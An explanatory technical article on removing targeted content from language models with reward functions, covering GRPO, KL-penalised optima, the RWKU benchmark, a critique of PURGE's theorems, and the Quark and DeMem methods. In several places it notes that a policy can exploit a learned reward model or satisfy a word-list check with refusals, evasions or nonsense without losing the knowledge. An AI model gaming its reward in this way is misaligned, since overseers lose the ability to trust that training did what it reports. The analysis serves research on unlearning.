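# Using reward functions to remove targeted content from language models while keeping general performance

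## What does it mean to remove content from a model with a reward?

Large language models learn from more text than anyone could vet, and they sometimes reproduce abuse, private details or pages of a copyrighted novel from it. Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove such material from a trained model without training a new one from scratch, which costs too much to do on request for a large model. One approach uses reinforcement learning. A developer chooses the content to remove (the target), writes a reward function that scores each answer, giving low scores to those that contain the target, and trains the model to score higher. Ideally, the target disappears from the model's answers and the rest of its behavior stays the same.

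*RWKU* (Real-World Knowledge Unlearning; Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that lists 200 famous people for a model to forget one at a time, including the novelist Stephen King. Much of the recent work on rewards reports results on it. A model that has forgotten King should no longer supply his pseudonym, Richard Bachman, but it should still name the actor who played Jack Torrance in the film of *The Shining*.

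### The model as a policy

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one and adds it to the text. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over answers to any prompt, which reinforcement learning researchers call a policy. For example, a model asked for Stephen King's pseudonym might name Bachman nine times in ten. The rest of the time, it may give a wrong or vague answer, or refuse. To the extent that a reward can remove this fact, it does so by moving probability from answers that name Bachman to answers that don't.

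In each round of training, the software samples several answers from the current policy, scores each with the reward function, and adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The next round samples from the updated policy. Unlike supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate given texts, this method doesn't require anyone to write the target answers. But the reward can only strengthen behaviour that already appears in the samples at least occasionally.

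A loop like this will accept any change that raises the score, including changes that wreck the model's prose or its arithmetic. Developers therefore usually charge for distance. They keep a frozen copy of the model as a reference and subtract a penalty that grows as the policy's answer distribution departs from the reference's:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

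Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the policy, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that distance is penalized. This objective has an exact optimum, which helps explain what such training can leave unchanged.

What the penalty protects depends on the choice of reference model. The reference is often the model before any unlearning, but Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *RULE*, first teach their model to refuse questions about the target and then freeze that version as the reference, so the penalty protects the new refusals along with the old abilities. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) notes that many implementations omit the penalty by setting $\beta$ to zero.

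### Where the score comes from

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers to the same question, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they would prefer. Its prediction becomes the reward. To remove King this way, raters would have to mark down answers that reveal facts about him, and the reward model would have to learn from their choices to distinguish content about King from content about horror fiction in general.

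A developer can replace human raters with a judge, an existing language model that applies written criteria to each answer. *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) uses a judge to make a model forget a named algorithm. The judge decides whether each response is readable and whether it discloses the algorithm. Readable responses that do not disclose it receive a higher reward.

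A verifiable reward scores an answer with a fixed check rather than a learned model of human preference. The idea comes from mathematics and programming. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) defines the usual reward as 1 if the answer is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. In *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2026) check for forbidden terms instead. Their method, PURGE, gives a reward of 1 when an answer contains none of the terms on a list and 0 when it contains any. They prefer this to RLHF because human ratings are noisy and because a policy can learn to exploit a learned reward model.

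Most work since 2025 on removing named knowledge uses judges or verifiable rewards. Zhang and colleagues match answers against refusal templates. *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability* (Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez, 2026) compares word lists, a trained refusal classifier and a judge within one training set-up. We can't assume that results from RLHF apply to these systems, because RLHF scores come from a model trained on human preferences. With a verifiable reward, a program can check that the words "Richard Bachman" are missing from an answer, but this doesn't show that the model has lost the knowledge.

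### One training step with four answers

Most of these systems train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. The older standard method, Proximal Policy Optimization, uses an extra network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO replaces that estimate by sampling a group of answers to the same prompt and comparing each answer's reward with the group's average.

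Take the prompt "What pseudonym has Stephen King published under?" and a word-list reward whose list includes "Richard Bachman". The policy might produce these four answers:

| Sampled answer | Score | Advantage |
|---|---:|---:|
| I'm not sure which name he used. | 1 | +1 |
| Richard Bachman. | 0 | −1 |
| He published several novels as Richard Bachman. | 0 | −1 |
| Many novelists publish under a second name. | 1 | +1 |

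The advantage says how strongly, and in which direction, the update should push an answer. For answer $i$ it is the score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

The mean of 1, 0, 0 and 1 is 0.5. Each score is 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. This uses the standard deviation formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which divides the sum of squared deviations by the number of answers. Software that divides by one fewer gives advantages of about ±0.87, which makes each push slightly weaker but doesn't change its direction.

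If only one of the four answers had avoided the name, its advantage would have been about +1.73 and the others' about −0.58. A success is therefore reinforced more strongly when it is rare in its group. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this as one of GRPO's biases. When nearly all the answers to a question succeed or nearly all fail, the small standard deviation inflates the advantages. If all four answers score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

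The update then assigns each answer's advantage to every token in it. In the third answer above, "several" and "novels" get the same −1 as "Bachman", although only the name revealed the fact. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) objects to this because a single score for the whole answer cannot pick out the tokens that carry the knowledge. For each token, the software computes the ratio of its new probability to its old one and clips that ratio to limit how far one batch can move the policy. Balbastre and colleagues set the limit at 0.2, so once the probability of a token with a positive advantage has risen by a fifth, the update stops rewarding further increases.

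GRPO also applies the KL penalty to each token. If $\rho$ is the reference's probability for a token divided by the policy's, the penalty is $\rho-\log\rho-1$, which is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. Halving a token's probability from 0.5 to 0.25 gives a penalty of 2 − 0.69 − 1, or about 0.31. Both *DeepSeekMath* and Balbastre and colleagues multiply this by a $\beta$ of 0.04, which reduces it to roughly 0.012, a small amount compared with an advantage of 1.

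### Three meanings of "removed"

The first and fourth answers in the table earned the same reward because a word list cannot distinguish a claim of ignorance from a change of subject. Removing content from a model can mean quite different things, and whoever designs the reward has to choose one of them.

In the weakest sense, removing content means that the model does not say it. PURGE rewards this directly by counting any answer that avoids the listed terms as a success, even if the answer is vague, wrong or about something else. Balbastre and colleagues also want the model to give a useful answer when the question leaves room for one. For a question about King, that might mean discussing horror fiction in general without revealing anything about him.

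Removal can also mean that the model refuses the question. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the probability of a refusal should approach 1 on prompts about the target, and the probability of an informative answer should approach 1 on all other prompts. The two meanings can lead to different rewards for the same response. "I can't help with questions about Stephen King" earns the full reward under their scheme, which rewards both refusing and naming the person, but would earn nothing under a word list that includes King's name.

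In the strongest sense, removal means that the model no longer holds the information. Zaradoukas and colleagues define this formally as exact unlearning, in which the parameters after unlearning follow the same distribution as those of a model retrained without the forgotten data. Hardly anyone can run that comparison for a large deployed model, because the training corpus is inaccessible and retraining is too expensive. Zaradoukas and colleagues leave open whether PURGE erases knowledge or only makes it hard to retrieve, and Balbastre and colleagues claim only a change in behaviour. This caution is justified because the rewards in these systems are based on the model's answers, not its parameters, so determining whether the information remains in the weights requires separate evidence.

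The meaning a developer needs depends on the purpose. If a chatbot insults its users, people mostly want it to stop saying the insults. A person who invokes the "right to be forgotten" under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation seems to be asking for something closer to the third meaning.

### Targets and prompt sets

The content to be removed can be a way of writing, such as abusive replies, or a particular string, such as a passage from *Harry Potter* that the model can recite or somebody's social security number. It can also be hazardous knowledge, such as how to get past an obstacle in making a biological weapon, or harmless technical knowledge, such as a named algorithm that researchers remove to see whether the model can reinvent it. Other targets are facts about one person, such as King. Jin and colleagues chose people as the targets for RWKU partly because it is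 clearer which facts concern King than which facts help with a weapon.

Training and testing need a forget set, which holds prompts or texts that call up the target content, and a retain set, which holds those on which the model should behave as before. A boundary set is a part of the retain set chosen because its prompts closely resemble forget prompts. Zhang and colleagues build theirs by having GPT-4o-mini rewrite forget prompts, replacing the forbidden name with a permitted one, such as Stephen King with J.K. Rowling.

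| Kind of prompt | Example | Behaviour wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Forget | What pseudonym has Stephen King published under? | No "Richard Bachman" |
| Boundary | What pseudonym has J.K. Rowling published under? | The usual answer |
| Neighbour knowledge | Who played Jack Torrance in *The Shining*? | The usual answer |
| General retain | How does a telescope work? | The usual answer |

The boundary prompt, about Rowling, has the same form as the question about King, so a model that has learned to refuse questions about authors' pseudonyms will fail it. The neighbour prompt, about Jack Torrance, is worded very differently but draws on a fact close to the target, so a model that has lost everything related to King will fail it.

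No forget set is complete, because what a model can produce about King may come from thousands of scattered pages, and the developer has only a sample of the prompts that would elicit it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model may learn not to answer the sampled questions but still answer others. They also conclude that nobody can assemble the true retain set, which would be the whole training corpus minus everything about King.

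### How RWKU tests forgetting

RWKU takes this difficulty as its starting point. A method under test receives the name of the target and the original model, with no texts to forget and none to retain. The benchmark's authors ranked famous people by the traffic on their Wikipedia pages and kept the top 200. GPT-4 wrote questions from those pages, and the authors kept the ones that an open model, LLaMA3 8B, could already answer, then checked them by hand. That left 13,131 probes of the forgotten knowledge:

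- 3,268 fill-in-the-blank sentences, such as one that gives King's birthplace as a blank followed by "Maine";
- 2,879 direct questions, such as the one about his pseudonym;
- 6,984 adversarial prompts of nine types, which put the question in another language, offer multiple choices, ask the model to play an expert, begin the answer for it, or try some similar trick.

Another 11,379 probes cover neighbour knowledge, found by following links from each person's Wikipedia page. Knowledge about a person sometimes overlaps with neighbour knowledge. Two of the published adversarial examples for King have William Golding as the correct answer, because Golding's *Lord of the Flies* influenced King. A model that had forgotten only King could still answer "William Golding", and the benchmark would count it as a failure to forget.

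Membership inference tests use the model's probabilities to estimate whether it was trained on a given text. The main one in RWKU compares the probability the model assigns to passages about the target with the probability it assigns to unrelated passages. After successful forgetting, the model should assign markedly lower probability to the passages about King. Finally, utility tests check general knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness, recall of trivia and fluency.

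The weak point is how RWKU scores answers. For all three kinds of forget probe, it computes ROUGE-L recall, the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the model's answer in the same order, and a lower score is better. If the reference is "Richard Bachman", then "He wrote as Richard Bachman" scores 1 and "Richard Matheson", which is wrong, scores 0.5. "I do not know the answer" scores 0, so a refusal counts as perfect forgetting, as would a string of nonsense.

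Jin and colleagues' results show how misleading a low score on direct questions can be. They fine-tuned LLaMA3 8B to reply that it did not know the answer to questions about a target person. Its score on direct questions fell from 76.4 to 13.4 (on a scale of 100), but its score on fill-in-the-blank sentences fell only from 85.9 to 72.7. The model had learned to decline questions but still completed sentences. In another test, they changed no parameters and instead instructed the model to behave as if it had never known the person. The score on direct questions dropped to 1.9, the lowest of any method they tried on that model, while the score on neighbour knowledge fell from 90.7 to 55.7.

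The same thing happens with rewards. When Balbastre and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model with a reward for refusal alone, its RWKU forget score fell by a median of 0.26 (on a scale of 0 to 1) across ten people. In a separate check on held-out questions, the model refused or avoided the topic in a median of 100 percent of its answers.

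## What would a perfect reward change, and what would it leave alone?

Suppose a developer has a flawless detector for the target content. Every answer that contains the target scores −c, every other answer scores 0, and training finds the policy that maximizes this reward minus the KL penalty. That policy has an exact formula, so we can calculate how much target content would remain after training and what would happen to the other answers.

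### The formula for the best policy

For a single prompt, training tries to maximise the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference. That divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the new policy's answers. Since the reward r(y) equals β log e^{r(y)/β}, both terms fit under one logarithm:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}=-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

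The values in the last denominator don't add up to 1. Dividing them by their sum, Z, turns them into a probability distribution:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

Z doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is zero when two distributions match and positive otherwise. The best policy is therefore π\*, which is the old policy times e^{r/β}, renormalised. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof and traces the result to earlier work on control as inference.

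Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, e^{r/β} is the likelihood of the evidence that an answer is acceptable, and π\* is the posterior. With c/β = 5, this likelihood is about 0.0067 if the answer contains the target and 1 if it doesn't.

With β set to zero, the objective does not depend on how the policy spreads its probability among the highest-scoring answers, so a model that replied "I don't know" to every prompt would score perfectly.

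### What happens to the other answers

For any two answers a and b, Z cancels out of the ratio of their new probabilities:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)}\,e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

If neither answer contains the target, both score 0 and their relative odds stay exactly as they were. This is the precise sense in which a reward can remove one thing and leave the rest alone. Take the prompt "Name an author who used a pseudonym" and a model that must forget Stephen King:

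| Answer | Old probability | New probability at c/β = 5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Stephen King | 0.20 | 0.0017 |
| George Eliot | 0.40 | 0.499 |
| Mark Twain | 0.30 | 0.374 |
| Anyone else | 0.10 | 0.125 |

Eliot is still four-thirds as likely as Twain. If the model would never have given a target answer to a prompt, the formula changes nothing for that prompt.

An ideal reward moves the probability of the removed answers about King to the other answers in proportion to what they already had, however good or bad they are. Suppose a model answers "Richard Bachman" 99 percent of the time when asked for King's pseudonym, and half of the remaining 1 percent is "Richard Matheson". After complete removal, it will answer "Matheson" half the time. The reward doesn't teach a model to admit ignorance unless the old model already tended to. The PURGE model of Zaradoukas and colleagues, trained with a word-list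 reward, gave *The Sun Also Rises* as King's first novel.

The odds between harmless answers stay fixed only if they all score exactly the same. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) points out that linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. Suppose a judge gives one harmless answer 1.0 and another 0.8 because it is slightly less fluent. With β at 0.04, the formula multiplies the odds of the first over the second by e⁵, or about 148. A graded reward can therefore shift the odds among answers unrelated to the target.

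GX-Chen and colleagues regard the preserved odds as a defect because they want training to make rare good solutions more common, but a developer trying to remove content wants those odds preserved.

### How far the target falls, and what complete removal costs

If p is the old probability that an answer contains the target, the new one is

$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{-c/\beta}}{1-p+p\,e^{-c/\beta}}$$

Training multiplies the odds of a target answer by e^{−c/β}, so at c/β = 5 it divides them by 148. On the open prompt about authors with pseudonyms, the odds fall from 0.25 to 0.0017. On the direct question about King's pseudonym, they fall from 99 to 0.67, so the model still gives the target answer with probability 0.40.

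| Prompt | Old probability of target | New probability at c/β = 5 | KL cost of complete removal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Open prompt | 0.20 | 0.0017 | 0.22 nats |
| Direct question | 0.99 | 0.40 | 4.6 nats |

Complete removal divides the probability of every surviving answer by 1 − p. The logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability is then −ln(1 − p) for each of these answers, and so is its average, the KL divergence. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) note in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* that this filtered distribution is closer to the original, in KL, than any other that always satisfies the filter. Any policy that eliminates the target must therefore diverge from the original by at least −ln(1 − p) nats, the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural.

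The direct question ends at 0.40 because that minimizes the sum of the expected penalty and the KL, measured in units of β. Leaving the model alone incurs an expected penalty of 4.95 for target answers. Removing the target completely avoids that penalty but adds 4.61 in KL, which is barely better. The best compromise totals 4.09, with about 2.0 from the remaining target answers and 2.1 from KL. The better a model knows a fact, the more KL it takes to remove it. Bringing the direct question down to 0.0017 as well would take a c/β of about 11.

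Typical settings go well beyond that. With a reward of 1 or 0 and a β of 0.04, c/β is 25, and the formula predicts that a target answer with an original probability of 0.99 will appear about once in a billion samples. If a trained model produces the target answer much more often than this, a weak objective is unlikely to be the reason.

### Discarding answers gives the same distribution

A developer could get the same result without any training by sampling from the original model, discarding any answer that contains the target, and sampling again. A harmless answer with probability π_ref(y) can come out on the first draw, on the second after one discard, on the third after two, and so on. Its total probability is

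$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,(1+p+p^2+\dots)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{1-p}$$

The optimum approaches this as c/β grows without limit. For a finite c/β, the software would keep a target answer with probability e^{−c/β} and discard it otherwise.

Korbak and colleagues make the connection with the example of a dialogue system that must never curse. Strings with curses get probability zero, and all others keep their original probability up to the constant Z. (Their definition of the filter swaps its two values, but the intention is clear.) Discarding outputs until one passes the filter takes an average of 1.25 draws for the open prompt and 100 for the direct question. The filter repeats this process on every request, while training requires extra computation only once.

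To check a trained model, developers can filter the original model's answers to some prompts and compare them with the trained model's answers to the same prompts. Any difference beyond sampling noise is a change that an ideal strong reward wouldn't have made. A match wouldn't show that the trained model had lost its knowledge of King, because filtering the original model's answers doesn't remove any of that knowledge from the model.

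### Where training departs from the formula

Korbak and colleagues separate two ways to fail. A developer can specify the wrong distribution, or training can fail to reach the right one.

Detector errors belong to the first kind, and even a low error rate can have a large effect. Suppose that a detector catches 95 percent of target answers and never flags a harmless one, and that the penalty is strong enough to eliminate everything it catches. A list that contains only "Richard Bachman", for example, might miss "He wrote as Dick Bachman". Missed answers receive no penalty, so the formula scales up their probability along with that of the harmless answers. On the open prompt, the final leakage is about 1 percent. On the direct question, missed answers originally had a probability of 0.0495 and harmless ones only 0.01, so after renormalising, 83 percent of answers still reveal the pseudonym.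 False alarms instead remove harmless answers along with the target.

Training can also miss the right distribution because all prompts share one set of parameters. The formula treats each prompt separately, but an update that makes "Bachman" less likely after a question about King may change the answer to a question about J.K. Rowling. Korbak and colleagues note that a given network may be unable to represent the optimal distribution. The KL penalty can limit such side effects only on the training prompts. If those are all about King, training never computes the reward or the penalty on an answer about Rowling.

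Even on the training prompts, the policy may lose harmless answers that the optimum, π\*, keeps. Kruszewski and colleagues show that π\* approaches the filtered distribution as β shrinks, but that training moves the policy towards π\* by minimising KL(π‖π\*). This divergence heavily penalises producing answers that π\* excludes, but only lightly penalises omitting some that π\* includes. The policy can therefore stop producing the targeted content but give only a few safe replies.

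GX-Chen and colleagues dispute this explanation for the loss of variety after reinforcement learning. They argue that the optimum itself is often concentrated on a few answers, so even perfect training would lose variety. But under their own ratio formula, the optimum for a two-valued removal reward preserves the spread among harmless answers, so the explanation from Kruszewski and colleagues is more relevant here. Kruszewski and colleagues ran their experiments on theorem proving, so the importance of their explanation for removal remains untested.

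It is also unclear how much the penalty matters in practice. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) observes that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the policy has moved a set distance. A developer who stops early gets a policy partway to the optimum, and the formula doesn't describe that policy.

### Why GRPO takes c/β out of the designer's hands

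Doubling the penalty c doubles both the spread of a group's rewards and the standard deviation that GRPO divides by, so c cancels out. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, works out what replaces it for 0/1 rewards, assuming no clipping and an exact solution at every update. The best policy is still the reference times an exponential, but the role of c/β passes to

$$\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{q(1-q)+\epsilon}}$$

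where q is the share of target answers under the previous policy and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A developer who sets c = 1 and β = 0.2 might expect a c/β of 5. In the first update, the effective value is 12.5 on the open prompt and about 50 on the direct question. As leakage falls below one half, the standard deviation shrinks and the effective value rises further.

Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, analyse the KL term as GRPO's authors wrote it. They find that its gradient is that of the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(π_ref‖π), so the final policy isn't an exponential reweighting of the reference. Treating "contains the target" and "doesn't" as the two possible answers in their formula for large groups gives a third set of predictions:

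| Analysis, with c = 1 and β = 0.2 | Leakage, open prompt | Leakage, direct question |
|---|---:|---:|
| Plain KL-penalised reward | 0.0017 | 0.40 |
| GRPO according to Mroueh | below 0.000001 | below 0.000001 |
| GRPO according to Vojnovic and Yun | 0.0016 | 0.038 |

Both analyses of GRPO predict much stronger suppression on the direct question than the designer's choice of c and β would suggest. Answers with equal rewards still get the same multiplier, so the relative odds of harmless answers don't change. However, both analyses describe ideal training.

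### What PURGE's theorems guarantee

Zaradoukas and colleagues support PURGE with two theorems, one about leakage and one about utility. For the leakage theorem, they imagine that each update mixes a fraction α of the original policy back into the new one. If p_t is the leakage after t updates, p₀ the original leakage, η the step size and ε the clipping limit, then

$$p_{t+1}\le(1-\alpha)(1-\eta\varepsilon)\,p_t+\alpha\,p_0$$

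The theorem states that final leakage is at most the original model's. A method that did nothing would satisfy this bound. The paper counts the theorem as confirmed when the average reward rises during training. That rise shows that leakage fell, but it doesn't test any stronger guarantee.

PURGE doesn't mix in the original policy. A corollary in the paper's appendix sets α to zero and reaches a much stronger conclusion: every update multiplies leakage by at most 1 − ηε, so leakage tends to zero. The proof depends on the false claim that a zero reward and clipping guarantee this minimum reduction for every forbidden answer to every prompt. Clipping limits how far an update has an incentive to move an answer's probability, but it doesn't set a minimum. If all the sampled answers to a prompt are forbidden, their advantages are zero and the reward doesn't lower the probability of any of them.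 An update can also raise the probability of a forbidden answer that wasn't sampled, because the model uses the same parameters for all answers.

Even if the claim held, the guaranteed rate would be too slow to be of much use. Zaradoukas and colleagues list step sizes from 6 × 10⁻⁸ to 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the methods they compare with PURGE. At a step size of 10⁻⁶ and a clipping limit of 0.2, the corollary would guarantee a halving of leakage only after about 3.5 million updates.

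The corollary also seems to contradict the exact optimum, which always leaves some target content when β is positive and the reference is fixed. PURGE's published algorithm avoids the contradiction by replacing the reference with the current policy at the start of each outer round. Under the plain formula with c/β = 5, leakage on the direct question would fall from 0.99 to 0.40 after one round and 0.0045 after two. But the penalty would no longer measure how far the model had moved from the original.

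The utility theorem concerns any score u between 0 and 1, averaged over retain prompts:

$$\Delta_u\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{new}}\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{old}})}$$

This inequality is sound because the change in an average score can't exceed the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to any set of answers. Pinsker's inequality limits that distance to the square root of half the KL divergence. Zaradoukas and colleagues report a KL of about 0.05, which gives a bound of 0.158. They describe this as a relative drop of about 16 percent, but the bound is on the absolute change. Their original model scored 0.348 on truthfulness, so the bound allows a fall to 0.19, a loss of 45 percent.

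The more serious problem is that the theorem requires the KL divergence on retain prompts, but the reported 0.05 comes from a curve recorded during training, and PURGE trains on questions about the person to be forgotten. A small divergence on questions about King does not limit how much the model's answers about other subjects, such as telescopes, can change.

The theorem also requires the divergence between distributions over whole answers, while PURGE's training objective computes it token by token. Divergence adds up over the tokens in an answer, so if 0.05 is a per-token average, a 20-token answer has a divergence of 1 nat and the bound rises to 0.71. At 40 tokens the bound reaches 1 and no longer limits the change.

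If 0.05 does describe whole answers, the theorem also limits forgetting. Leakage is a score between 0 and 1, so it could not have fallen by more than 0.158 on those prompts. By the formula for complete removal, 0.05 nats is enough only where the target originally appeared in fewer than 5 percent of answers.

The reported value doesn't hold for every run either. Across 20 people, a few runs spiked to much higher divergences, and Zaradoukas and colleagues note that these models performed worse than the others. To get a guarantee, a developer would have to measure whole-answer KL on retain prompts, including ones close to the target. Guaranteeing that a score falls by no more than 0.01 would require an average divergence of at most 0.0002 nats.

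## How are rewards built against a kind of text, such as abuse or memorised passages?

The formula for the ideal policy assumes that a detector exists, but a developer has to build one. This is easiest when a program can recognise the target from a single answer. A classifier can usually tell that a reply is abusive without knowing much about the conversation, and a program can compare a continuation with the training document it may have copied. The detector also determines what the model learns to write instead, because training rewards any answer that scores well.

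### A classifier that scores abuse

Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to stop producing toxic text. Their reward came from Perspective, a Google classifier that rates how rude or disrespectful a comment is. They converted its rating to a scale from 0 for toxic to 1 for harmless. Quark predates GRPO and turns these scores into training in an unusual way:

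1. The model writes a continuation for each of 85,000 prompts. The classifier scores them, and they go into a pool.
2. The software sorts the pool by score and cuts it into five equal parts. Each part gets its own label, a special token that stands in front of the prompt.
3. The model learns to imitate the continuations in every part, each behind its own label.
4. The model writes new continuations behind the best label. These join the pool, and the cycle repeats.

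After training, the developer always generates with the best label. The model has seen bad continuations too, but only behind labels that mark them as bad. For a continuation $y$ to prompt $x$ with label $\ell_k$, training maximises

$$\log \pi(y\mid x,\ell_k)-\beta\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x,\ell_k,y_{<t})\big)$$

The first term rewards imitation, and the second uses a KL divergence to keep the model close to the original GPT-2 at every token $t$, given the tokens before it. This divergence is the reverse of the one in the ideal formula, so it is largest where the new model has stopped using words that the original often used.

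Lu and colleagues tested the resulting model on 10,000 harmless prompts, generating 25 continuations for each. They measured fluency by perplexity, which is low when another language model (here a larger GPT-2) predicts the text well. They measured variety by the number of distinct two-token sequences relative to the length of the text.

| Model | Probability of at least one toxic continuation in 25 | Perplexity | Variety |
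|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original GPT-2 | 0.520 | 11.3 | 0.85 |
| DExperts, which steers the model as it writes | 0.128 | 32.4 | 0.84 |
| Proximal Policy Optimization, same reward | 0.044 | 14.3 | 0.80 |
| Quark | 0.035 | 12.5 | 0.80 |

The gain carried over to story-writing prompts, where the probability fell from 0.610 to 0.018. However, Perspective supplied both the reward and the test score, so a model that had only learned to write toxic text the classifier misses would also have scored well. Lu and colleagues therefore asked people to compare pairs of continuations. The raters judged Quark's less toxic in 21 percent of pairs and GPT-2's less toxic in 7 percent. The drop in the table is larger, but it reflects the most toxic of 25 continuations per prompt. If continuations were independent and prompts equally risky, the table's 0.520 would correspond to about 3 percent of single continuations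 being toxic, and 0.035 to about 0.14 percent.

The KL term did little to protect the rest of the model's behaviour. Without it, perplexity on a separate set of prompts rose only from 12.7 to 13.3, and variety stayed at 0.79. Training on only the best fifth of the pool reduced the probability of toxic text further, to 0.014, but raised perplexity to 21.9 and lowered variety to 0.43. Lu and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to the top-scoring samples. Training on the whole pool, good and bad, seems to have preserved more of the original model's behaviour than the KL term did.

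The trained model can still write toxic text. Throughout training, continuations generated after the worst label were more toxic than those generated after the best. Lu and colleagues suggest deleting the parameters for the bad labels before releasing a model, which would make toxic text harder to produce but wouldn't fully prevent it. They also warn that the model inherits Perspective's social biases, since the reward penalises any text the classifier wrongly scores as abusive.

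Quark had more trouble when the prompt made the unwanted text likely. In a second experiment, a sentiment classifier rewarded positive continuations. The share of positive continuations rose from 50 to 95 percent on neutral prompts, but reached only 47 percent on prompts that GPT-2 had never continued positively. We would expect this, because removing a model's usual answers incurs a high KL penalty.

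### Counting repeated phrases

Some properties need no classifier. Small language models often fall into loops, and Lu and colleagues rewarded GPT-2 for avoiding them with a fixed formula, an early verifiable reward:

$$r(y)=\prod_{n=2}^{4}\frac{\text{distinct } n\text{-token sequences in } y}{\text{all } n\text{-token sequences in } y}$$

The text "the cat the cat the cat", with each word as one token, contains five two-token sequences, of which two are distinct. Two of its four three-token sequences and two of its three four-token sequences are distinct. The reward is the product of these fractions, 2/5 × 2/4 × 2/3, or about 0.13. A text with no repeated two-token sequence scores 1.

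The main alternative was unlikelihood training, which directly lowers the probability of tokens that would repeat earlier text. Both methods started from a version of GPT-2 trained on Wikipedia articles. To induce repetition, Lu and colleagues had the models always choose the most probable next token.

| Training | Repeated two-token sequences | Reward formula's score | Perplexity on real text | Overall human rating |
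|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary training | 69% | 0.04 | 24.2 | 1.96 |
| Quark | 40% | 0.35 | 26.2 | 2.77 |
| Unlikelihood | 24% | 0.61 | 28.6 | 3.00 |
| Both | 19% | 0.67 | 28.0 | 3.87 |

Unlikelihood training outperformed Quark on repetition because it could act directly on the offending tokens, while Quark's reward scored the text as a whole. A reward is a less direct method when a developer can identify the bad tokens, although Lu and colleagues still improved the result by combining the two. Abuse can depend on a whole sentence, so developers often have no specific list of tokens to make less likely.

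### Rewarding distance from a memorised passage

A memorised passage gives the developer a text to compare against. Kassem (2023), in *Mitigating Approximate Memorization in Language Models via Dissimilarity Learned Policy*, an early version of the method known as DeMem, rewarded a model for continuing training documents differently from how they really continue. He used GPT-Neo models of three sizes and 15,000 extracts from their training corpus, chosen because models recite them easily. The model received 50 tokens of an extract and wrote the next 50. The basic reward was

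$$r(y)=100-\mathrm{SacreBLEU}(y,\,y_{\text{true}})$$

SacreBLEU is a translation metric that scores how many short word sequences two texts share, from 0 for no overlap to 100 for an exact copy, so a reward based on it is verifiable. Kassem trained with Proximal Policy Optimization and a penalty for distance from the original model (β = 0.2).

He chose a graded score over a ban on exact copies because a model can evade such a ban with trivial edits. In his example, a model has memorised the name, address and phone number of a woman called Alice Green. If the model changes "187 Bob Street" to "187 Queen Street", the sentence is no longer an exact copy, but it still contains her phone number. It scores 84.92 for similarity, so it would earn a reward of only about 15 out of 100.

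Kassem tried two variations. One subtracted perplexity from the dissimilarity score, with each weighted 0.5, to protect fluency. The other replaced word overlap with BERTScore, which uses a neural network to compare the meaning of two texts. He evaluated all three versions on 1,500 extracts kept out of training. Each cell below gives dissimilarity, where higher means less copying, followed by perplexity.

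| Model size | Word overlap | Word overlap and perplexity | BERTScore |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 125 million parameters | 82.8 / 5.3 | 78.3 / 4.8 | 67.7 / 4.0 |
| 1.3 billion | 72.1 / 3.7 | 52.0 / 2.9 | 53.2 / 2.6 |
| 2.7 billion | 71.5 / 6.1 | 80.8 / 8.6 | 61.8 / 4.5 |

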